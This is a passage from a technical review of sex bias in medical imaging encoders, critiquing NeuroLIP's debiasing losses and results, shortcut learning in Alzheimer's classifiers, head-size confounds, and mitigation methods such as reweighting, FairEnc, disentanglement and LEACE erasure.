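CLIP compares one embedding of the whole scan with one embedding of the whole text. NeuroLIP does this too, with a sigmoid loss like SigLIP's, but it also keeps separate embeddings for parts of the brain (brain tokens) and for the words of the text (text tokens). A mechanism called attention then builds a different version of the scan for each word. With the text tokens as the rows of $T$ and the brain tokens as the rows of $V$, it calculates

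$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{TW_q\,(VW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),\qquad F=A\,VW_v$$

$W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of the vectors compared in the first formula. The softmax turns each row of $A$ into positive weights that add up to 1. The row for "male", for example, contains the weight of each brain token for that word, and the same row of $F$ represents the scan using those weights.

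A second loss works on these word-specific versions. For attribute $a$, scan $i$ and text $j$, let $y$ be +1 if the two people have the same value of the attribute and −1 if they do not, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity between the word and the scan as seen through it. The loss for the pair is

$$\ell_{a,i,j}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-y\,t\,s}}$$

where $t$ is a learned scale factor. The paper prints this formula without the minus sign and the logarithm. Taken literally, that version would push matching pairs apart, so it is probably a misprint.

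Two further steps are meant to keep the sensitive attribute away from the diagnosis. The first is the attention-distance loss, which rewards the model when the disease word and the sensitive word give their weight to different brain tokens. The second reverses the sign of $\ell$ for the sensitive attribute, so that training no longer pulls scans towards the right word for sex. The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{global}}+\sum_a g_a\,\ell_a-\beta\,\lVert A_{\text{disease}}-A_{\text{sensitive}}\rVert_2$$

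with $g_a=-1$ for the sensitive attribute, $g_a=+1$ for all others and $\beta=0.001$. (The paper prints 1 in both cases, but its description makes the −1 clear.)

Suppose there are three brain tokens, and the disease word gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the word for sex gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the distance between the two sets of weights is 0.14. If it gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the distance is 0.85. The distance can never exceed 1.41, so with $\beta$ at 0.001 this term changes the loss by at most 0.0014 per pair of words, while learning a two-valued attribute can change it by 0.69. Separating the two words' weights also does not guarantee that the brain tokens used for the disease contain no information about sex, because many parts of the brain may carry it.

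A more basic weakness of reversing the gradient is that it can favor a model that still encodes sex. A model that encodes no information about sex gives scans a similarity of 0 to both words, so $\ell=0.69$. With $t=10$, a model that makes every man's scan as dissimilar as possible from "male" has $\ell=10$. Reversed training favors the second model, although anyone could read sex from it perfectly by swapping the two words. Brown and colleagues' shortcut test avoids this because it reverses the gradient only in the shared layers, while the part that predicts the attribute is still trained to be correct. In NeuroLIP, $L_{\text{global}}$ also rewards encoding sex, because it still matches whole scans with texts that state the person's sex.

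### NeuroLIP's results

Yang and Li used two public collections, ABIDE (403 people with autism and 468 without) and ADHD-200 (356 people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and 582 without, some of whom had several scans). For each method, they trained five models on different parts of the training data and averaged the results on a fixed test set. BrainNetTF is trained only on diagnostic labels, and FairCLIP is a version of CLIP designed to reduce differences in image-text similarity between groups. Gaps are in percentage points.

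| | ADHD-200: AUROC | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | ABIDE: AUROC | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainNetTF | 0.555 | 12.26 | 13.65 | 0.717 | 13.12 | 21.40 |
| CLIP | 0.591 | 11.65 | 11.73 | 0.712 | 15.60 | 22.92 |
| SigLIP | 0.600 | 9.88 | 10.49 | 0.719 | 10.32 | 20.00 |
| FairCLIP | 0.580 | 11.53 | 10.85 | 0.711 | 11.60 | 19.12 |
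| NeuroLIP | 0.627 | 8.59 | 6.18 | 0.724 | 7.92 | 16.70 |

NeuroLIP has the smallest gaps in both collections and the highest AUROC, but only the ADHD-200 results in the table concern sex. For ABIDE, the sensitive attribute is whether the person would fill in the child version of a social behaviour questionnaire (under 18) or the adult version. The text also states the person's age, which NeuroLIP treats as an ordinary attribute. Training therefore pushes scans away from the words "child" and "adult" while pulling them towards the age that determines which word applies.

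The ADHD-200 results come from a small test set. The reported sensitivities and specificities are consistent with 77 scans with ADHD and 94 without. If a model had a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 76% for both sexes, and half of each group were female, chance alone would produce an equalized odds difference of about 11 points on average. An uneven sex ratio would make that difference larger. Because all five methods were tested on the same scans, some of this noise cancels out when comparing them, but the paper doesn't report the spread across the five models, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop from 13.65 to 6.18 is real.

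The diagnoses are also poor. A model that guesses at random would have an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of tests of this size. BrainNetTF and FairCLIP fall within that range, and CLIP is at its edge. NeuroLIP does better, but it finds only 39% of the ADHD cases, so small gaps in its error rates mean little.

Yang and Li also trained versions without one or both of the debiasing steps:

| | ADHD-200: AUROC | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | ABIDE: equalized odds difference |
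|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.591 | 9.26 | 12.34 | 18.54 |
| Attention distance only | 0.589 | 9.49 | 9.12 | 18.32 |
| Reversed gradient only | 0.607 | 7.85 | 8.22 | 18.28 |
| Both | 0.627 | 8.59 | 6.18 | 16.70 |

On ADHD-200, each step seems to lower the equalized odds difference, and the two together lower it most. But adding the attention distance to the reversed gradient makes demographic parity worse, and on ABIDE neither step has much effect alone. A three-point reduction in one gap is also surprisingly large for a term with so little weight in the loss, and variation between training runs could explain part of it.

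Yang and Li did not train a probe to predict sex from the embedding, so these measurements do not establish how strongly NeuroLIP encodes sex. Its smaller gap could come from weaker encoding, from a diagnosis that does not depend on the encoded information, or from a change in how many people the model flags.

### The claim that contrastive training uses sex as a proxy

To explain why NeuroLIP is needed, Yang and Li write that earlier work has shown that standard contrastive methods encode sex differences in connectivity as proxies for psychiatric diagnoses. They cite *Contrastive Learning as a Polarizer* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2024), which contains no brain scans or diagnoses. Such a finding would be important because it would establish that a contrastive brain model both encodes sex and depends on it for diagnosis.

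Park, Oh and colleagues used contrastive learning to make language models less prone to gender stereotypes. They paired social media posts with the stereotypes they implied and had ChatGPT write a statement rejecting each stereotype. Training pulled each post towards the fair statement and pushed it away from the stereotype. This reduced how often the language model BERT preferred the stereotypical answer in test sentences about gender from 60.3% to 54.2%, where 50% would mean no preference. The study did not examine brain connectivity.

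NeuroLIP's table does not support the claim either. On ADHD-200, where the attribute is sex, CLIP has slightly smaller gaps than the supervised model. CLIP has larger gaps than the supervised model on ABIDE, but there the attribute is age. SigLIP has smaller gaps than the supervised model on both datasets.

An encoder trained on texts that state sex would plausibly learn to detect it from brain scans, because functional connectivity differs between the sexes. In *Machine learning or morphometric scaling?*, Sapuan, Jamaludin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies that used software to predict the sex of healthy people from brain MRI. Most studies of resting-state fMRI, the kind NeuroLIP uses, reported accuracies between 80% and 90%, and the best reached 94.7%. Neither paper tested whether an encoder that learns sex then uses it to diagnose autism or ADHD.

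### Skewed training sets and Alzheimer's disease

The most direct evidence that a brain-imaging model can come to depend on sex comes from classifiers trained on diagnostic labels, without text or contrastive training. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network (ResNet50) and a SwinTransformer on structural MRI, which shows anatomy rather than activity.

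The researchers first tested whether the networks could predict sex and race. In ADNI and OASIS-3, two collections for research on ageing and Alzheimer's disease, the F1 scores (which combine precision and sensitivity) were between 0.87 and 0.93 for women and men. For race, the scores were 0.98 or 0.99 for White participants but 0.77 to 0.91 for Black participants, who were far fewer. ADNI's test set had only 17 Black participants, so a couple of errors would noticeably change the score for that group. Results were similar in the Human Connectome Project (HCP), a third collection made up of healthy younger adults.

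For the main experiment, Achara and colleagues trained the networks to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition in ADNI. In the baseline, the training and test sets had the same mix of sexes within each diagnosis. They also built three skewed datasets, two by sex and one by race. In a dataset skewed by sex, most training scans came from, for example, men with the disease and healthy women, while the test set had the opposite pattern.

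Performance fell in both sex-skewed datasets, and the F1 score fell more for Alzheimer's disease than for normal cognition. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that were common in training and dropped for the rare ones. This pattern would be expected if the network used sex as a shortcut, whereas a general drop in performance would have lowered accuracy for every combination.

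Reversing the pattern makes the test very sensitive. The sex-only rule is right 70% of the time in the example cohort, but it would be right 50% of the time in a balanced cohort and only 30% in a mirror-image one. A drop measured this way therefore looks larger than the one Knopp and colleagues would have found with their balanced test patients, and it reflects a change that few hospitals would see. The experiment shows that brain classifiers can learn the shortcut, but it does not measure how much a classifier trained on ordinary data relies on sex.

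The effect of race was weaker, but the experiment had little chance of showing a strong one. ADNI has so few Black participants that the researchers could not skew the data as severely or build a second dataset. One of the networks got worse at recognizing Alzheimer's disease in Black participants, but Achara and colleagues point out that it may have been trained on too few such cases.

They also asked whether the skewed networks looked at the same parts of the brain as networks trained to predict sex. GradCAM, a method that highlights the areas of an image that raise a network's score, gave them a ranking of brain regions for each network. From the ranks of the skewed network they subtracted those of the baseline network, and they did the same with the ranks of the network for sex or race. They then correlated the two sets of differences:

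| Skewed dataset | ResNet50 | SwinTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, first | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, second | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because both differences subtract the same baseline ranks and would correlate at about 0.5 even if the three networks had nothing in common. Achara and colleagues ran a permutation test to allow for this. On the first sex-skewed dataset, the correlation passed the test for both networks, and on the second it passed for neither. The correlation for race passed for SwinTransformer, but at 0.08 it is hard to read as a sign of shared regions. The drop in performance is better evidence of a shortcut than the maps are.

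### Anatomy or scanner settings

A model that predicts sex from a brain scan could be using the brain itself or the way the hospital took the scan. The brightness of each tissue in an MRI scan depends on the scanner and its settings. Radiologists call the differences in brightness between tissues "contrast", a term unrelated to contrastive training. Hospitals use different settings and see different patients, so contrast could reveal sex by identifying the hospital, as a watermark on a chest X-ray could.

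In *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026) used existing software to separate anatomy from image contrast. One program turns a scan into an image that keeps the anatomy but evens out the brightness. Another, MR-CLIP, is a contrastive model that matches scans with the settings recorded in their file headers and produces 512 numbers describing image contrast. They trained one network on whole scans, one on the anatomy images and a smaller one on the 512 numbers. The table gives each network's balanced accuracy in predicting sex.

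| | Whole scan | Anatomy | Image contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-3 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| ADNI | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| HCP | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| All three together | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Trained on one, tested on another (average of six pairs) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Removing differences in brightness hardly affected the prediction, so most of the signal lies in the anatomy. Image contrast alone carried a weaker signal, which rarely transferred to another dataset. Accuracy fell to 0.50 or 0.51 in three of the six pairs of training and test datasets. The exception was a network trained on ADNI and tested on OASIS-3, which reached 0.70.

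The anatomical signal transferred better between datasets, though not perfectly. A network trained on HCP, whose participants average about 29 years old, reached only 0.61 on ADNI, whose participants average about 75. The networks may have learned differences between young men and young women that need not hold in old age.

Comparisons between columns are limited because the network for image contrast was smaller than the others, and Avci and colleagues caution against treating the scores as pure measures of information. For a type of scan called FLAIR, for example, they predicted sex with an accuracy of 0.71 from the whole scan but 0.75 from image contrast. The 512 numbers describing contrast come from the scan, so they can't contain more information about sex than it does, and the network for whole scans must have missed part of the signal.

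The separation was also incomplete. A linear probe could predict the volume inside the skull fairly well from the numbers that describe image contrast, with an R² of 0.81 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average). Avci and colleagues attribute most of this to links between scanner settings and the kinds of people scanned, because the header information alone gave an R² of 0.74. That is surprisingly high for settings that are supposed to describe only the machine, so some header fields may reflect the individual patient. An auditor would want to check them one by one.

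These results suggest that standardizing brightness across scanners will not be enough to remove information about sex from a brain-imaging model. They also suggest that removing anatomical information would risk removing signs of Alzheimer's disease, which also appear in anatomy.

### Head size

Much of the anatomical signal may simply be size. Sapuan and colleagues put the average difference in brain size between men and women at 8–12%. If head volume is 10% larger in men on average and has a standard deviation of 8% within each sex, a randomly chosen man has a larger head than a randomly chosen woman 81% of the time. Head size alone would then give an AUROC of 0.81.

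The studies in the review predicted sex from structural scans with accuracies of up to 98%, but only a minority of the most accurate ones corrected for head size or tested on scans from elsewhere. One study predicted sex from grey matter volume with 90% accuracy, but the differences between the sexes shrank considerably when its researchers controlled for head size. Sapuan and colleagues conclude that many models may be detecting head size rather than differences in brain organization.

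Neither of the two Alzheimer's-related studies above rules out head size as an explanation. Achara and colleagues left the brains in their original proportions. Avci and colleagues aligned the scans by shifting and rotating them, which preserves head size, and a probe predicted the volume inside the skull from their anatomy images with an R² of 0.95. Head size may also explain some of the differences among Bajar and colleagues' five brain encoders.

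Size matters for diagnosis as well. Suppose the hippocampus has an average volume of 4.0 cm³ in healthy men and 3.6 cm³ in healthy women, and Alzheimer's disease reduces it by 15% in both:

| | Healthy | With Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Men: volume | 4.0 cm³ | 3.4 cm³ |
| Women: volume | 3.6 cm³ | 3.1 cm³ |
| Men: share of a head volume of 1,600 cm³ | 0.25% | 0.21% |
| Women: share of a head volume of 1,440 cm³ | 0.25% | 0.21% |

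When a disease shrinks the brain, a model that uses only brain volume will confuse sick men with healthy women, because men's brains are larger on average. Dividing volume by head size removes the problem without giving the model the patient's sex. Storing head size may therefore help an encoder detect disease, even though a probe can also use it to predict sex.

The right correction for head size uses the volume inside the skull. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain but not the skull, so dividing by brain volume would hide part of the disease. Brain regions also don't grow in exact proportion to the head, so regressing each region's volume on head size usually works better than dividing by it.

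An auditor can check whether a probe has learned more than head size by pairing men and women with the same diagnosis and nearly the same head volume, then repeating the test on those pairs. If the AUROC falls to about 0.5, head size explains the result. Men with large heads and women with small heads will have no match, so the test needs a larger sample than the original.

### Direct tests of contrastive brain models

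At least one study has directly tested whether an image-text encoder captures sex from brain scans. In *Decipher-MR*, Yang, DSouza and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder on about 200,000 MRI series from all parts of the body, first on scans alone and then contrastively on scans and their radiology reports. They tested the encoder after each stage, so their results show what contrastive training added to the same network.

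The Decipher-MR paper reports how well a small neural probe, trained on top of a frozen encoder with either 138 or 1,384 labelled scans, predicts sex from ADNI brain scans. The table gives the average AUROC over 50 random splits for Decipher-MR and some of the encoders it was compared with.

| Encoder | Training | 138 scans | 1,384 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decipher-MR, first stage | MRI without text | 0.978 | 0.994 |
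| Decipher-MR, both stages | MRI, then MRI with reports | 0.983 | 0.995 |
| MedImageInsight | Medical images with text and labels | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| DINOv2 | Everyday photographs without text | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| BiomedCLIP | Images and captions from journal articles | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| BrainSegFounder | Brain MRI without text | 0.626 | 0.774 |

Sex could be predicted almost perfectly from Decipher-MR embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.995. The diagnosis can't explain this, because by the formula for the imputation ceiling, a single diagnosis would give that AUROC only if the shares of men and women who have it differed by 99 percentage points. Sex was also much easier to predict than Alzheimer's disease, which the same kind of probe, with 688 labelled scans, distinguished from normal cognition with an AUROC of 0.826.

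Contrastive training with reports barely changed the encoding of sex. The score for predicting sex was already 0.978 before the encoder had seen any text, and it rose by half a point at most. In the comparison of chest X-ray encoders, by contrast, the models trained with text revealed sex less than RAD-DINO did. The Decipher-MR result is better evidence about the effect of text because it compares the same network before and after training with reports. But this second stage was short and used a low learning rate for the encoders, so it may have changed them too little to remove information about sex. A language model had also stripped the reports of details unrelated to the images, which probably left few mentions of sex to learn from.

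The task is easy with these scans because the researchers left the skull and face in most of them, so the probe could use features outside the brain. That may be why DINOv2, which was trained on everyday photographs, does as well as the medical models.

MR-CLIP provides a second direct test, since it is also a contrastive model. Its "captions" are scanner settings and don't mention sex, yet sex could be predicted from its embeddings with accuracies of 0.71 to 0.81 within a dataset.

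Yang, DSouza and colleagues also trained probes on one sex and tested them on the other. Predictions of age and body region were worse than when the probes were trained and tested on the same sex, and best when the training set included both sexes. This shows that a probe trained on one sex can learn patterns that fit the other less well, and that leaving women out of the training data would harm them even without a shortcut. It doesn't test whether the predictions depend on sex, because sex can't help to predict anything within a group of only men.

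### Error gaps and untested models

Studies of other brain models have measured error gaps between groups, but not whether the embeddings encode sensitive attributes. In *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2025) used CLIP's method to train a model called Prima on 221,147 brain MRI studies and their reports. They first used a language model to reduce each report to a list of findings, because reports can introduce bias. In a test on 29,435 patients, Prima reached an average AUROC of 0.92 over 52 diagnoses, and they conclude that it is fair across sensitive groups.

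Shortening the reports may keep sex out of the text used for contrastive training, but the version of Prima that reached an AUROC of 0.92 also takes as input the patient's clinical history and the reason for the scan, where sex is most likely to appear. An auditor would have to test this version separately from the scan-only version, which had an AUROC of 0.90.

*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compares AUROC by sex, age, race and scanner manufacturer for cancer, hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain), swelling and dementia. It reports broadly similar performance, except between scanner manufacturers for two types of scan. This suggests the model ranks patients about equally well within each sex, but it could still miss more disease in one sex at the cut-off a hospital chooses.

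Two further models use captions that state the patient's sex, which should make the encoder most likely to learn it. *Revisiting CLIP* (Petersen, Licht and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 62 brain scans paired with sentences such as "The gender of the patient is female." It tested only whether the model could locate tumours. Its data would also be a poor basis for a sex probe, because the 77 scans came from 47 patients and were split by scan rather than by patient.

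The other model is fMRI-TAMCL, which Danso, Gyamfi and Farias (2026) tested on several datasets, including both of NeuroLIP's. Its text includes sex, age and IQ as well as a description of brain activity. On ABIDE, its accuracy in diagnosing autism, measured as the average minus the standard deviation, was 83.9% with all its inputs and 81.8% with only the text about the person, so the brain data added about two points. As in Nicolae and Mocanu's experiment with cognitive scores, text this informative may leave the image encoder with little to learn about the disease. When Danso and colleagues tested the model on hospitals it had not seen in training, its average accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 84.7% on a random split, which suggests that it also relies on features of particular sites. They did not report a probe for sex or separate results for men and women.

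There is even less evidence on whether the models' diagnoses depend on the sex signal. No study seems to have removed that signal from a contrastive brain model and checked whether its diagnoses change. NeuroLIP would be a good place to start, because ABIDE and ADHD-200 are public and its design already includes versions with and without the debiasing steps. Researchers could compare those versions by training a probe to predict sex among people with the same diagnosis. If the reversed gradient merely teaches the model to prefer the wrong word, the probe will be as accurate with the reversed gradient as without it.

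## Removing sex information and testing the repair

A developer can reduce the influence of sex by changing the training data, the captions, the training loss or the finished embeddings. A hospital that buys a trained encoder can usually change only the embeddings and the classifier that uses them.

### Balancing the diagnosis within each sex

The most direct remedy is to make the diagnosis equally common in men and women during training, so that sex no longer helps to predict it. Each patient gets the weight

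$$w=\frac{n_{\text{sex}}\times n_{\text{diagnosis}}}{n\times n_{\text{both}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, $n_{\text{sex}}$ the number of the same sex, $n_{\text{diagnosis}}$ the number with the same diagnosis and $n_{\text{both}}$ the number who share both. For a sick man in the example cohort, the weight is 1,000 × 1,000 / (2,000 × 700), or 0.71.

| | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
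|---|---|---|---|
| Sick men | 700 | 0.71 | 500 |
| Healthy men | 300 | 1.67 | 500 |
| Sick women | 300 | 1.67 | 500 |
| Healthy women | 700 | 0.71 | 500 |

Unequal weights reduce precision somewhat. The weighted cohort is equivalent to 1,680 equally weighted patients by the usual measure, which divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Keeping 300 patients from each row and discarding the rest would leave only 1,200.

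The contrastive loss compares patients within a batch, so the simplest way to use the weights is to sample patients for each batch in proportion to their weights. This removes the 0.082-nat reduction in loss from encoding sex when captions give only the diagnosis. When captions state the patient's sex, encoding it can still reduce the loss by 0.69 nats. If the encoder is already trained, the developer can still apply the weights to patients when training the diagnostic probe.

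The same weights would do harm if the cohort came from two clinics, A and B, and the disease was equally common in both sexes at each clinic. After weighting, 56% of the men at clinic A would count as ill, compared with 88% of the women, and the odds ratio between sex and disease within each clinic would change from 1.0 to 0.18. Balancing the diagnosis within each clinic works better here. If each clinic's more common diagnosis gets a weight of 0.67 and its rarer one a weight of 2, half of each sex counts as ill at both clinics, and the effective sample size is 1,500 patients.

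Randomly distorting the scans is a cruder change to the data, but it requires no record of anyone's sex. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, sheared, shrank and warped the images. The difference in error rate between the sexes fell by 22% for findings on chest X-rays and by 31% for Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. Shrinking may explain part of the brain result, because randomly scaling images to between 80% and 100% of their original size hides small differences in head size. A head with 10% more volume is only about 3% longer in each direction. The brain test set had 243 scans, probably from about 55 people, so the 31% is imprecise.

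### Rewriting captions and changing the loss

FairCLIP, from 2024, adds a penalty to the CLIP loss when scans match their own notes better in one group than in another:

$$L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda\sum_g d(S,S_g)$$

$S$ is the distribution of similarities between the scans in a batch and their own notes, and $S_g$ is the same distribution for group $g$ alone. The Sinkhorn distance $d$ measures roughly how far the values of one distribution would have to shift to match the other, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does not remove sex from the embeddings. If every scan had a similarity of 0.8 to its own note, the penalty would be zero even if men's and women's embeddings lay in completely separate regions.

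FairEnc also changes the clinical notes. Elhabebe and colleagues had a language model, Qwen, write one version of each note without demographic details and five versions with random ones. For example, a note that mentioned neither sex nor race became one about a 65-year-old Black woman with the same eye findings. When the sex in a note is random, it carries no information about the scan, so encoding sex no longer helps the model match scans to notes. Sex could still help if it correlated with the diagnosis, but glaucoma was about equally common in men and women in the training data.

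The full loss, with the weights they chose, is

$$L=L_{\text{align}}+0.01\,L_{\text{text}}+L_{\text{dict}}+L_{\text{MI}}+L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ matches scans with the rewritten notes in CLIP's way. $L_{\text{text}}$ pulls together two versions of the same patient's note and pushes apart the notes of different patients. For $B$ patients, with $f$ and $f^+$ for the embeddings of the two versions, it is

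$$L_{\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{(f,f^+)}\log\frac{e^{\cos(f,f^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{f'\neq f}e^{\cos(f,f')/\tau}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the other note embeddings in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity count.

The remaining terms act on the image encoder. $L_{\text{dict}}$ trains a dictionary of 64 vectors and describes each scan by how close it is to each one. $L_{\text{MI}}$ penalizes differences between the groups' average descriptions. $L_{\text{adv}}$ trains the encoder to raise the errors of small networks that predict the sensitive attributes. These networks keep learning to predict correctly, so the encoder can't raise their errors by training them to give the wrong label, as it can with NeuroLIP's reversed gradient.

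The dictionary penalty can be zero while the embeddings still reveal sex. Suppose there are two dictionary vectors, and every man's scan lies equally close to both. Half the women's scans match the first vector and half match the second. The averages are the same for men and women, so the penalty is zero, but each scan's position relative to the two vectors still reveals the patient's sex. Elhabebe and colleagues reject some other estimators of mutual information because they give only a lower bound, which can fall without the true value falling, but their own estimate has the same limitation.

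They trained on Harvard-FairVLMed, a collection of 10,000 images of the back of the eye with clinical notes, and repeated each experiment three times. The table gives the average results for glaucoma by sex, with differences in percentage points.

| Method and way of diagnosing | AUROC, women | AUROC, men | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 0.654 | 0.723 | 3.5 | 8.2 |
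| FairCLIP, zero-shot | 0.622 | 0.675 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| FairEnc, zero-shot | 0.713 | 0.775 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| CLIP, linear probe | 0.713 | 0.765 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| FairCLIP, linear probe | 0.717 | 0.763 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| FairEnc, linear probe | 0.731 | 0.787 | 1.9 | 7.4 |

FairEnc improved diagnosis for both sexes but did little to narrow the gap between them. In zero-shot use, women's AUROC was 6.2 points below men's, compared with 6.9 points for CLIP. With a linear probe, the gap was slightly larger than CLIP's. The equalized odds difference fell in zero-shot use, but only by about one and a half standard errors, and it rose with the probe. FairCLIP had a smaller AUROC gap in zero-shot use, but its results were worse for both sexes.

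On a second dataset of 1,158 images from 656 patients in Egypt, FairEnc's equalized odds difference was 2.5 points, compared with 3.3 for CLIP. But FairEnc's AUROC was lower than CLIP's for both women (0.718 vs. 0.760) and men (0.700 vs. 0.729). Elhabebe and colleagues did not report how well a probe could predict sex from any of these embeddings.

### Separating disease from sex inside the network

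Disentanglement gives disease and sex separate parts of the embedding and penalizes any statistical dependence between the two. The diagnosis then uses only the disease part. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several such methods with rebalancing. They used small image classifiers trained on labels, with no text, and two numbers each for disease and sex. The loss was

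$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

where $z_1$ is the disease part, $z_2$ is the sex part and $D$ measures how strongly they depend on each other.

One experiment used sex as the shortcut for pleural effusion on chest X-rays. Men with an effusion and women without one made up 95% of the training images, an odds ratio of 361. The researchers tested on a balanced set and on a set with the pattern reversed. They also measured how often a nearest-neighbour probe could identify a patient's sex from the disease part of the embedding, compared with 50% for guessing. They rebalanced the data by repeating images from the rare groups.

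| Method | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, reversed test | Sex predicted from the disease part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial network | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |
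| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% |

Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation, which measures whether patients who are far apart in one part of the embedding tend to be far apart in the other. But for sex and effusion, diagnosis was just as good with rebalancing alone, since 0.84 and 0.85 differ by much less than the variation between training runs. Adding distance correlation mainly made sex harder to read from the embedding. That matters for privacy, but a developer who only wants to stop the diagnosis from relying on sex could start with rebalancing. The mutual-information method did as well as the combination but took 52 minutes to train instead of 3.

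Maximum mean discrepancy performed poorly, and its formula suggests a reason. The researchers used it to compare the distributions of values in the two parts, so the penalty would be near zero if the parts were identical copies, even though they would then be completely dependent.

An imbalance of 95% is extreme, but on the chest X-rays, several methods already helped when 70% to 85% of the men in training had an effusion. The example cohort is at the bottom of that range. With handwritten digits, where line thickness was the shortcut, the researchers saw no substantial benefit at imbalances up to 85%.

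### Erasing sex from finished embeddings

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, changes embeddings without retraining the encoder. For a two-valued attribute such as sex, it has five steps:

1. Calculate the average embedding $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together.
2. Subtract $\mu$ from each embedding and multiply by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. This step, called whitening, gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations.
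3. Find the direction from the average woman to the average man in the whitened embeddings.
4. Remove each patient's component along that direction.
5. Multiply by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ and add $\mu$ back.

With $P$ for the projection onto the direction from step 3, the result is

$$r(x)=x-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Men and women now have the same average embedding. On the patients used to fit the eraser, no linear classifier can predict sex better than a constant guess, as measured by logistic loss or any other convex loss. Of all the linear transformations that achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least in average squared distance. The transformation is the same for everyone, so new patients don't need a sex label.

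### One erasure cannot hide sex both ways

He et al. proved that when sex and diagnosis are associated, no erasure method can hide sex from linear classifiers both across all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis, unless it also removes the signal they use to predict the diagnosis.

To prove this, consider any linear diagnostic score whose average depends only on the diagnosis, with mean $g_1$ for sick patients and $g_0$ for healthy ones. In the example cohort, men average $0.7g_1+0.3g_0$ and women average $0.3g_1+0.7g_0$, a difference of $0.4(g_1-g_0)$. Hiding sex across the whole cohort requires this difference to be zero, so $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, and the score no longer separates the sick from the healthy.

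He and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a two-dimensional drawing. With the numbers of the example cohort, picture a sheet of paper on which sick patients lie to the right of healthy ones and men lie above women. Because more of the men are sick, the line from the average woman to the average man runs upwards and also to the right. LEACE removes that slanted direction, and with it part of the difference between sick and healthy. Apart from scale and starting point, each patient is left with one number, the diagnosis coordinate minus 0.4 times the sex coordinate:

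| | Diagnosis coordinate | Sex coordinate | After LEACE | After removing only the upward direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick men | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Healthy men | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Sick women | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Healthy women | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Average man | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average woman | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

After LEACE, men and women have the same average, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can still read the patient's sex from the number. The patients are in the reverse order of the earlier example with the numbers 1 to 4. LEACE also reduces the distance between sick men and healthy women from 1 to 0.6, and with realistic noise the two groups would overlap.

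The lost accuracy is predictable. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every group, and the AUROC within each sex is $A$, the AUROC for sick men against healthy women becomes

$$\Phi\big((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\beta$ is 0.4, the share of men with the diagnosis minus the share of women. For sick women against healthy men, the minus sign becomes a plus. An AUROC of 0.80 within each sex then gives 0.69 for the first comparison and 0.88 for the second. Overall, a score that ignored sex would fall from 0.80 to about 0.755.

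Erasure can also create a gap in error rates between men and women. Under the same assumptions, a score that does not depend on sex misses 28% of ill patients of each sex if the cut-off is the average score. After LEACE, women score higher than men with the same diagnosis, and the same cut-off rule misses 20% of ill women and 36% of ill men.

All this depends on a strong association between sex and the finding. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the typical odds ratio between sex and a chest finding was 1.1, so $\beta$ is at most about 0.02 and the conflict hardly matters.

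### The task-conditional eraser and the chest-tube test

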